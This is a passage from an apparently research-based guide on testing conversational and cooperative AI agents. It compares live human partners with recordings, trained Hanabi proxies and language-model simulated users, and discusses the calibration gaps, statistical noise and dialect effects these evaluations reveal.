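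The 17-point gap reflects Epoch's work and standards, and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite one. The average is also sensitive to individual tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, a 50-point difference on one moves the average by 4.5 points. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task after Claude Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on the first try most of the time. Dropping it is reasonable for tracking what remains to be automated, but the average then leaves out work a model can already do.

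A model could grade this work for far less money, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An organiser who uses human judges should still guard against bias by removing the models' names, mixing in work by people, and having two judges grade some items independently. If the judges disagree by 15 points on the same report, a 17-point difference between two models on that report is weak evidence that one is better.

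Grading finished work can't show how an agent would respond when a colleague interrupts it, or whether it would ask about an unclear request. If people will work with the agent throughout a task, judges can supplement live partners but not replace them.

### Role-playing, practice and familiarity

Paid participants may tolerate a bad agent for longer than real customers would because they want the payment, or give up sooner because they don't actually need the problem solved. A tester can reduce these differences by paying a bonus for a correct outcome, then check for any that remain by comparing the participants' messages with those of a few real customers who have agreed to take part. If the customers write longer opening messages, leave out more details or quit earlier, the assigned tasks need changing.

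The mix of participants can change the result as well as its precision. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, 19 of the 29 people counted as experienced players. They rated Other-Play lower than novices did, but the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. A sample with more novices would probably have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot. The 2025 experiment recruited mainly from a university's pool of volunteers and did not collect ages, to protect privacy. If the airline knows that a third of its customers rarely fly, it can report results for infrequent flyers separately and give them a third of the weight in the average. A later section describes differences between user groups on τ-bench.

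How much practice to allow participants depends on the claim. Chattopadhyay and colleagues let each worker take part only once, for ten games, because people who know an AI well are better at predicting its answers. A small number of workers usually do most of the tasks on crowd-work sites, so without this rule a few experienced workers could have dominated the results. The limit suits a claim about new users, but ten games may underrate an agent that takes time to understand if people will use it every day for a year. Plotting success by session number shows whether people are still improving when the test ends. The participants in *CooT* played 21 scored games, which is enough to plot this, although tiredness could eventually lower their scores.

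### Careless workers and workers who use a chatbot

Testers who recruit online will also get participants who make little effort. Some GuessWhich workers typed single words such as "people" instead of questions. This didn't appear to affect the agent's performance, and real users do the same, so excluding these workers would have been wrong.

Excluding sessions because they went badly is riskier. When Carroll and colleagues collected games between people to train their human models, they removed games that were too short or scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. That makes sense for imitating competent play, but it would be a serious mistake in a test of an agent, because an agent that is a bad partner produces bad games, and the rule would remove them. The airline should exclude people only for reasons the agent can't have caused, such as failing the comprehension test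 or taking part twice under different names.

A newer problem is the participant who has a chatbot write their side of the conversation. The airline then believes that it is testing its agent with people when part of the test is one language model talking to another. Random assignment spreads these workers across both groups, but they still hide differences between the agents. If a share $q$ of participants do this, and their chatbots succeed equally often with either agent, a true difference $d$ shrinks on average to

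$$(1-q)\,d.$$

With $q = 0.3$, an 11-point lead shrinks to 7.7 points. Chatbots could also inflate both agents' scores if they describe a request more completely than a customer would.

Researchers should tell participants plainly that they must write their own messages, and the platform should log pasted text and the time taken to write each reply. A worker who repeatedly sends 80 polished words after four seconds is probably not typing them. Blocking paste is less effective because a worker can retype a chatbot's answer or let a program operate the browser. Games such as Overcooked are harder to outsource to a text chatbot because they require constant movement. Putting details of a booking task in a picture or short recording provides some of the same protection. A determined worker with a capable agent can still get around all of these measures.

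Supervision is a stronger check. The researchers ran all of the 2021 Hanabi sessions over video calls, which took a lot of time and helped keep the sample at 29. The airline could supervise a random fifth of its sessions and compare them with the rest. If the unsupervised participants write much longer messages and succeed much more often, it has reason to distrust their data. It should set its rule for removing suspect sessions in advance, apply it without looking at a session's outcome or which agent was in it, and publish the results with and without those sessions.

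## Replacing the live partner with recordings, trained proxies or simulated users

Each time the airline changes its agent, it needs new sessions with people, because the old ones show how customers responded to the old version. When DeepMind tested agents with live partners in a simulated house, each agent took about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or some 180 hours of play. Testers therefore look for a less time-consuming substitute, which can be a recording of a person, a program trained to behave like one, or a language model instructed to play one. The right choice depends mainly on what the partner has to do once the agent starts acting.

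### Handing a recording over to the agent

DeepMind's Playhouse is a simulated house with several rooms, furniture and objects to move. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes the Standardised Test Suite, which compares AI solvers without a live setter.

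Each scenario comes from a recording of two people playing. The harness replays the start and makes the agent repeat the human solver's movements, so the agent sees what that person saw. At a takeover point, such as just after the instruction, the replay stops and the agent acts on its own for a fixed time. In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to make a pillow touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. A failing agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. Human judges watch a video of each attempt and mark the first moment of success or failure. The suite has 16 categories of 10 scenarios, and each agent attempts every scenario 10 times, producing 1,600 videos per agent.

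After the takeover, the agent's actions change what it sees, and the judges can accept any route to the goal, unlike in the driving tests that score a planned path against a recording. Replaying also removes a bias found in live sessions, where people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions.

Abramson and colleagues compared three cheaper measures with live interaction.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live interaction |
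|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks with automatic scoring | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

Predicting people's recorded actions does poorly partly because people do nothing at most moments, and a model gets as much credit for predicting one of those moments as for predicting the grasp that decides the task. For scripted tasks, a programmer must decide, for instance, how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and agents can learn the script. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that agents trained on six scripted tasks did badly on 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent.

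The reported $p$-values imply that these correlations were based on only about 19 agents. The 95% interval for the 0.81 is therefore roughly 0.55 to 0.93, so the suite's lead over scripted tasks is likely but not certain. The agents were also variants of one design, and the driving studies suggest that scores that are easier to obtain work best in that situation.

The suite needed less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing did, and DeepMind could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with a quarter fewer annotators. But people still have to judge each new agent's videos, and they make mistakes. On reference videos with known answers, the judges were right nearly 90% of the time. Human solvers averaged only about 73% on the suite, although experts came close to 100%, so matching the human average is a low standard for an agent. When Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 of the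 human failures, they traced 41 to judging problems such as excessive strictness and found that in another 25 the player had not tried.

The main drawback is that the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the agent can't hand them an object or ask which candle they mean. If the airline replayed a customer's opening message and then let its agent take over, an agent that asked for the booking reference would get no reply and fail, while one that guessed the booking might pass. Recordings suit requests that need no further input from the person.

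The harness also has to restore the exact state at the takeover point. This is easy when the state is a database in a file, but DeepMind needed a lot of engineering to do it for a 3D world, and it is probably impossible in a real building.

### Training a program to play like people

A human proxy agent keeps responding throughout the episode. Building one requires many records of people doing the task, which are available for the card game Hanabi because enthusiasts play it online at hanab.live. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the site to build two proxies for each player count. The players all followed the H-Group conventions, a shared set of rules about what a hint means.

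In the first stage, neural networks learned to imitate people by predicting a player's next move from what that player had seen and done so far. They predicted about two thirds of the moves in unseen two-player games, but they played unreliably. When these imitators played with copies of themselves, 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games ended with a score of zero. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero, and one odd move can put an imitator in a position that people rarely reach, where it has few examples to imitate.

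Reinforcement learning can make the program more robust, but two copies that practise together may invent a private code. The second stage therefore added a penalty for moving away from human play. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{imit}}(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{imit}}(a\mid h)}{\pi(a\mid h)}.$$

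Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{play}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which trains the proxy to score higher. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's choice probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the imitator's, $\pi_{\text{imit}}$, given the history $h$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much playing like a human counts relative to scoring well.

Suppose in some position the imitator gives a hint 70% of the time, discards 20% and plays a card 10%. A proxy that makes these moves 60%, 25% and 15% of the time has a divergence of 0.02. One that hints 5%, discards 5% and plays a card 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.9. The penalty is largest when the proxy rarely makes a move that people often make.

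In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues trained two-player proxies with different weights and had each one play 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| $\lambda$ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

Without the penalty, the program never scored zero with its copy, but it coordinated badly with the imitator and predicted only half as many human moves. With a very heavy penalty, the program showed some of the imitator's fragility again. The final two-player proxies used penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3.

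### Entering the Hanabi challenge

The organisers released 3,079 human games for entrants to train on and kept the rest private. They host the proxies on their own server, where an entrant's agent sends moves and receives only what a player would be allowed to see. Entrants pre-register their evaluation and get a key that works once, for 1,000 games in each version of Hanabi they enter. This stops a developer from practising with the proxies or submitting many variants and publishing only the luckiest result.

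In an optional second track, the agent predicts the next move in unseen human games. This is a static prediction benchmark on the same game, so the challenge also compares the two methods. These are the organisers' baselines for two players.

| Agent | Average score with proxies, out of 25 | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, no human data | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Trained as a partner for an imitator | 19.4 | 10.82 |
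| Trained with a varied group of agents | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Same method as the proxies, on the released games | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Trained only with copies of itself | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The two tracks rank the agents very differently. The imitator predicts human moves best but plays worst, and the second-best player is second-worst at prediction. The rank correlation between playing well and predicting well is about −0.2 for these seven agents and −0.1 for the six in the three-player version that have both scores. With so few agents, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but in both versions a developer who chose the best predictor as a teammate would have picked the worst one.

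The best partner has to understand people's hints and give hints they can use, but it can do both without choosing the same moves people would. The loss also penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, which puts agents trained to commit to one good move at a disadvantage.

The organisers also tried a language model, DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 5.4 in two-player games and 9.9 after they added the H-Group conventions to its prompt. It led the three-player table with 14.6, while an agent trained by the same method as the proxies scored 14.0. But DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, so its small lead is weak evidence that it plays better.

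### What the proxies were checked against

Dizdarević and colleagues found that their proxies played well with the original imitators and predicted 63% of moves in unseen two-player games, slightly fewer than the imitators did. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and when they played a card, they knew about as much about it as people did. The researchers also reviewed one game move by move and judged that the proxy had followed the conventions in 88% of its moves.

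None of these checks had a proxy play with a new human partner. The imitators, the unseen games and the statistics all come from the same collection of past games, so they show that the proxies resemble the people in that collection but can't show that an agent which does well with a proxy will do well with a person. The researchers call direct play with people the ultimate validation and leave it to future work.

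The collection is also selective. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026), the released two-player games exclude any that scored below 13 or ended in three mistakes. The released games average about 23.4 points, compared with 18.5 in a wider set from the same site. The private training games average 23.1 and include no zero scores either. The proxies therefore represent skilled players in games that went well, all using one family of conventions.

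Changing the partner can reverse how two agents rank. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) paired the same agents with a bot from the Hanabi challenge and with another called Will-Hanabi. The Off-Belief agent averaged 19.7 points with the challenge's bot and 5.2 with Will-Hanabi, while Claude Sonnet 5, using the basic H-Group conventions, averaged 13.5 and 12.8.

A proxy of this kind reacts within a game, because its choices depend on its partner's earlier moves. But its weights stay fixed, so it starts the next game with no memory of the last. The Overcooked players in Carroll and colleagues' study learned to work around their partner's habits, which this proxy would never do. It also has no opinion of its partner, so it can't replace people's ratings.

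### Writing the part of a simulated user

Customers can type anything, whereas Hanabi players choose from a short list of moves, and few companies have a hundred thousand recorded conversations about one task. Most conversational tests therefore prompt a language model to play the user. The prompts in τ²-bench (also written tau2-bench), the successor to τ-bench, are a useful example, and Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) print them in full in *τ²-Bench*.

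| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Book a one-way flight from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26 |
| Facts the user knows | Name and user ID |
| Facts the user doesn't know | The number of the flight they took on May 10 |
| Conditions | Take the same flight as on May 10 and add a second passenger, but travel alone if the total exceeds $500 |
| Persona (telecom tasks) | A retired librarian, aged 64, who is uneasy with technology |
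| What to reveal, and when | Give details as the agent asks for them, and invent nothing |
| When to stop | When the goal is met, when the agent transfers the call, or when the scenario doesn't cover what is happening |

Listing the facts that the simulated user doesn't know is as important as listing the others. This user can't give the flight number, so the agent has to find it in the booking history. If the prompt didn't say that the user doesn't know the number, the model playing the user might make one up, and the agent would fail by relying on it.

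A simulated user can also help the agent too much. If the model playing the customer can see the expected result, it may mention a refund that the agent hasn't found yet. *CARE* (2026), a system for testing customer-service agents, prevents this by giving the simulated user only what a customer would see, such as messages and page results. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the user has a goal and a few hidden details, answers direct questions about those details and declines to answer any others. The agent must get all other information from the company's systems, and reviewers can check the user's replies against a short list.

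### Letting the user act

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose customers can also operate a simulated phone. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the customer has 30 for reading or changing the phone's settings. In one task, the phone has no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent can't fix either problem itself, so it has to ask the customer to check the phone's status, turn off airplane mode, check again and reseat the card. The scorer then checks whether the phone is connected.

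The tools also make the simulated user's answers more reliable. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated user reads the setting instead of guessing. Two annotators checked each conversation in a set for mistakes by the simulated user, such as contradicting its instructions.

| Part of τ²-bench | Conversations with a user error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
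| Airline, user can only talk | 47% | 13% |
| Retail, user can only talk | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom, user has tools | 16% | 6% |

If these rates are typical, a perfect agent would score about 87% on the airline tasks. The samples were only 50 or 100 conversations each, and the simulated users ran on GPT-4.1, so a tester should repeat the check with the model they plan to use.

Giving some of the tools to the user also lets a tester separate an agent's ability to solve a problem from its ability to guide someone else through the solution. Barres and colleagues removed the user and gave the agent the user's tools and a written summary of the problem. Success on telecom tasks was 18 percentage points higher than in the normal setting for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the user through the repair. Based on the last column of the table, errors by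 the simulated user could account for up to about 6 points of each gap.

The user's persona also changed the scores. Agents tended to do better with a confident office administrator than with an anxious librarian. Users with no persona were about as hard to serve as the librarian, or harder, so leaving the persona blank does not produce an average customer.

Most simulated users act either through tools or by clicking on a web page. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, so the user can look up an order with a tool and then click a button on the site. The simulated tools return realistic errors, such as when the user tries to move an exam that starts within the hour. The agent then has to deal with a user whose attempted fix has failed.

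### One request, two customers

The rule about what a simulated user reveals can matter more than the user's request. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight to the 14th, has to land before noon and will pay at most £50. Two flights have seats. One lands at 10:30 and costs £45 to switch to, and the other lands at 16:00 and costs £20. The scorer passes the agent only if it books the morning flight.

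A customer who volunteers information gives the booking reference, the date, the deadline and the price limit in the first message. The agent looks up the booking, finds that one flight fits, asks for confirmation and makes the change.

A reticent customer writes only "I need to move my flight to the 14th" and then answers the agent's questions. The agent gets the booking reference, finds two flights and offers the cheaper one. If the agent mentions that this flight lands at 16:00, the customer objects and explains the deadline. If the agent mentions only the £20, the customer agrees and the agent books the wrong flight. The database, policy and scorer haven't changed, but the task now tests whether the agent finds out what the customer hasn't volunteered.

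Suppose agent A completes 95% of requests once it has all the facts, but brings up arrival times in 70% of conversations. Agent B completes 90% of requests once it has the facts, and brings up arrival times in 95% of conversations.

| | Forthcoming customers | Reticent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 67% |
| Agent B | 90% | 86% |

B is better if more than about 21% of real customers are reticent. A tester who simulates only forthcoming customers will choose A. The airline can estimate the share of reticent customers by reading the opening messages of a hundred real requests, and it should report the two columns separately in case that share changes.

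*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, with a simulated user who revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Average performance was about 90% when the models got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too soon and then stuck to their early answer. Real users could cause a larger drop because they may forget a detail, whereas the simulated user always supplied everything if the conversation went on long enough.

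Newer work suggests that training can remove most of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% on mathematics problems before training, and recovered 75% to 100% of the loss by training models on conversations of this kind. A tester therefore can't adjust a new agent's score by the drop measured in an old study.

### Models trained on real users' messages

Language models make unrealistic simulated users because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. They write complete, tidy messages and go along with suggestions. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to play the user instead. They had GPT-4o summarise what the person wanted in each of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. UserLM-8b learned to produce the person's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and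 to predict when the person would leave. The summaries were deliberately vague because a model with a detailed brief tends to repeat it.

| | GPT-4o with a prompt | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps to its original request | 71% | 95% | – |
| Ends the conversation at the right time (score out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |

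For the second row, the simulated user asked a quiz question with several possible answers, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually tried to answer instead of staying in the role of the person who needed help. Using a larger model does not solve this problem, as GPT-4o kept to its role less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter model were little better than an 8-billion-parameter base model at producing replies that could pass for a particular user's.

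The choice of simulated user also changed the assistant's score. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they had no score from real people on these tasks to compare it with. Some of the drop may be due to how the trained user, UserLM-8b, behaved. It passed on about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% to 87% for the prompted models, although it was also more likely to skip details that the assistant didn't need. It often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular name for a function. Real users do both, but not necessarily as often.

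### Choosing a substitute

| | Recorded scenarios | Trained proxy | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Recording once, then human judges for every agent | A large set of human records and heavy training, then very little per episode | Writing and checking prompts, then about 6 cents per conversation for the user in τ²-bench |
| Repeatability | Identical starts, but judges make mistakes | High, because the weights stay fixed and thousands of episodes are affordable | Lower, because wording varies and a provider may withdraw the model |
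| Reactivity | None after the takeover | Reacts within an episode, using moves people have made | Reacts to anything the agent writes, sometimes in ways no customer would |
| Risk of overfitting | Developers tune to a fixed set of scenarios | Agents learn one group's conventions | Agents learn one model's habits |

An organiser can reduce overfitting to recordings by adding new scenarios in numbered versions, as DeepMind planned. An organiser can also hide a trained proxy behind a server. Simulated users need more care because developers often train agents with the same popular models that testers use to play the customer.

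*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with different simulated users and then tested them with real people. Assistants trained with some of the simulated users did worse with people, and they also did worse with simulated users they hadn't trained with. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user did better with all nine unfamiliar user models than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. A tester should therefore find out which model the developer used as a training partner, and use at least one model from a different family to play the customer. If an agent's lead disappears when a different model plays the customer, the airline needs live sessions before it chooses an agent.

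## Checking a simulation against people and the physical world

A simulation can look convincing and still give the wrong score. Checking the score means running the same agent on the same tasks with real people, or on a physical robot, and comparing the results. In the Oxford study of medical advice, simulated patients did far better than real participants. In 2026, two groups made the same kind of comparison for τ-bench by replacing its simulated customer with people.

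### People in the place of the simulated customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in chats with a GPT-4o shopping agent. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant read the instructions for four of these tasks and chatted with the agent, and τ-bench's usual scorer marked the results.

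Because of how the researchers picked these tasks, the agent's success rate with the simulated customer was exactly 50%. With participants from the US, it was 45.2%. The difference is under five points, but larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. On the three tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the three that it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

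Outcome calibration error measures such gaps without letting them cancel. It sorts tasks into groups of similar difficulty, finds the gap between simulated and real success in each group, ignores the sign, and averages:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{g} w_g \,\big|\,p_g^{\text{people}} - p_g^{\text{simulated}}\,\big|.$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of human conversations in group $g$. Suppose the airline compares its simulated customers with real ones and gets these results.

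| Requests | Share | Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Easy | 30% | 90% | 85% | 5 |

The calibration error is $0.3 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 5 = 12$ points, although the overall success rates, 57% and 54%, are only 3 points apart. The airline can use this simulation to estimate how many requests the agent will complete in total, as long as the mix of requests stays the same, but the results would be misleading for deciding which requests to send to a human clerk.

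Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration error of 15.1 points for the US participants. The results also differed between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Success rate | All ages | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Calibration error, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 20.3 |

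The 11-point gap between the two groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited only White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The 33.4% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 22 people. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

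The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may communicate more clearly as a customer, or it may have seen τ-bench's public tasks in training. In either case, comparing two published scores requires checking that the same model played the customer in both.

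### How much of the calibration error is noise

Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success. This inflates the calibration error through regression to the mean, because extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The 0% group therefore probably contains tasks that the agent sometimes completes, even with the same simulated customer.

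The paper doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but a simple calculation gives an estimate. Suppose every task has the same chance of success with people as with the simulated customer, and all chances from 0 to 100% are equally common among the tasks. Then the average chance of success among tasks with $k$ successes in five runs is $(k+1)/7$.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated success rate | Expected with people if the stand-in is perfect | Found with US participants |
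|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | |

Even this perfect simulated customer would have a calibration error of 8.6 points. With only three tasks in each group, chance raises the expected error to about 11. (If the spread of task difficulty were closer to τ-bench's, these figures would be about 7 and 10.) Much of the reported 15.1 could therefore arise without any fault in the simulated customer, and the 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English is close to what a perfect one would get.

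Regression to the mean accounts for about 14 of the 31 points in the 0% group. It can't explain why people did much worse than the expected 57% in the 60% group, although one or two tasks that people found confusing would be enough to cause that. Regression to the mean may also explain the paper's finding that simulated users overestimate success on the easiest tasks in every country.

The same noise affects an experiment on politeness. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 changed difficulty group. Under the assumptions above, about 11 would also have changed group if the tasks had been rerun with the old prompt. The gap in success between dialects doesn't have this problem, since it compares people with people on the same tasks. A tester can avoid the problem by sorting tasks with one set of simulated runs and measuring simulated success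 with another.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

In a larger study at Carnegie Mellon University, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through all 165 retail and airline tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate batches of participants each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers sorted the tasks by the agent's average success with 31 different simulated customers, which leaves little room for regression to the mean.

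The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, with a success rate as high as 77.8%. It did worse with the four models that developers had trained to imitate people than with real people. Naous and colleagues had considered the lower scores with one of these models, UserLM-8b, more realistic, but the Carnegie Mellon team attributes the low scores to the trained models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

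The general-purpose models seem to have made the agent's job easier by writing more carefully than people do.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. A participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account and asked again. GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence, and the agent found the order at once. The participant finished in eight turns and GPT-4o in three.

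People and simulated customers also exposed different weaknesses. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They judged that the agent alone was at fault in 49% of those with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and that the customer alone was at fault in 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who reads only simulated failures will learn a lot about the agent's own errors but less about how well it handles a customer who has misunderstood something.

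To summarise how closely a simulated user resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors. Each behaviour score averages several measurements, and each measurement compares the simulated user's rate $m$ with the human rate $h$ using

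$$100 \times \frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}.$$

For politeness in the table above, this gives $100 \times 2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \approx 48$. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the last measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

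The model with the higher index is not always the better choice for a tester. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 models but an index of only 60.3, because its behavior was so unlike a person's. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with twice the calibration error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be better for estimating a success rate, and GPT-5.1 for finding out how the agent handles realistic conversation.

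Results also differed between batches of people, with a calibration error of 8.1 points (0.081 on the paper's scale), although another table in the paper gives 6.9. Each batch had about 33 conversations per difficulty group, so chance alone would produce an error of roughly this size. GPT-4o had the lowest error in the paper's main results, 9.6 points, but the full results list three models with lower errors, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched the human figure of 8.1. Even a model that simulated customers perfectly would have an error of about 7 points, slightly lower than a batch of people because each model's success rate averages three runs. The best simulated customers were therefore close to the limit of what this study could measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest error, 34 points.

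Prompting a model to act more like a person did not help in a small trial. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, hesitate and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but over 50 tasks its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. It also put dashes in 73% of its messages, up from 59%, while people used them in 1.7% of theirs.

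### When customers disagree with the scorer

After each conversation, the Carnegie Mellon participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They called 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's scorer marked as failures successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were thus about as likely to report success when the scorer recorded a failure as when it recorded a pass.

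The disagreement shows that a τ-bench score can't replace a measure of customer satisfaction, just as scores in Hanabi did little to predict which partner people preferred. The scorer may still have been right in some of those cases. For example, a customer may be happy with an exchange that the agent charged to the wrong card. Some of the 33% may also be correct refusals. Customers could mark in the survey that company policy had kept the agent from completing the task, and 81% of the conversations they marked this way had passed.

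Simulated customers don't fill that gap, because they are too generous. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.1 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, though it was slightly harsher than people on whether the agent had completed the task.

The participants in both studies were also playing a part, so they may have been more or less patient than customers with a real order. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also screened the conversations, using a language model to discard those in which the participant had not followed the instructions or had invented facts. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, and a researcher would have kept 6 of those. Such screening removes careless workers, but also people who misread or misremember things, as real customers do. If conversations with those people failed more often than the rest, 63.6% is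 too high, and the gap between people and the more generous simulated customers is larger than it appears.

### Planting faults in a simulated user

Few testers can recruit 451 people each time they change their simulated user, so many rely on measures of its quality. Such a measure is useful only if it falls when the simulated user gets worse. In November, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues at UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models by people's votes, tested this by deliberately making a simulated user worse (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026).

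The researchers started from records of real people working with agents on their own projects, such as web apps, games and designs. For each record, a model wrote a profile of the user, and a language model then played that user with a new agent. The researchers ran each session once normally and once with one of ten faults.

| What the fault should damage | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between agents | Favouring one agent; staying irritated because of the original agent's mistakes |
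| Typical patterns of behaviour | Approving broken work; stopping too early; giving every requirement at the start |
| Faithfulness to the particular user | Pursuing a different goal; dropping requirements; changing writing style; switching language; helping the agent debug |

A suite of measures was counted as catching a fault if at least one of its measures reliably fell. The suites from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, caught six faults each, and VISTA's caught five. The behavioural measures from the Carnegie Mellon study caught none. They count features such as message length and politeness, which need not change when a user approves broken work. None of the four suites detected a user who favoured one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks.

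Some scores improved when the researchers damaged the simulated user. VISTA's best measure rated groups of sessions in which the user approved broken work above groups of normal sessions about 99% of the time. Making the user stop early raised some of the researchers' own scores, because the undamaged user wrote more messages than real people and stopping early made the length of its sessions more realistic.

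Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also propose their own suite, which caught all ten faults. It scores a simulated user on whether its reactions rank agents as real users' reactions do, whether its overall behaviour resembles that of real users, and whether it keeps to the individual user's goal, requirements and manner. Because they designed both the faults and the suite, the perfect result is weaker evidence than if another team had chosen the faults.

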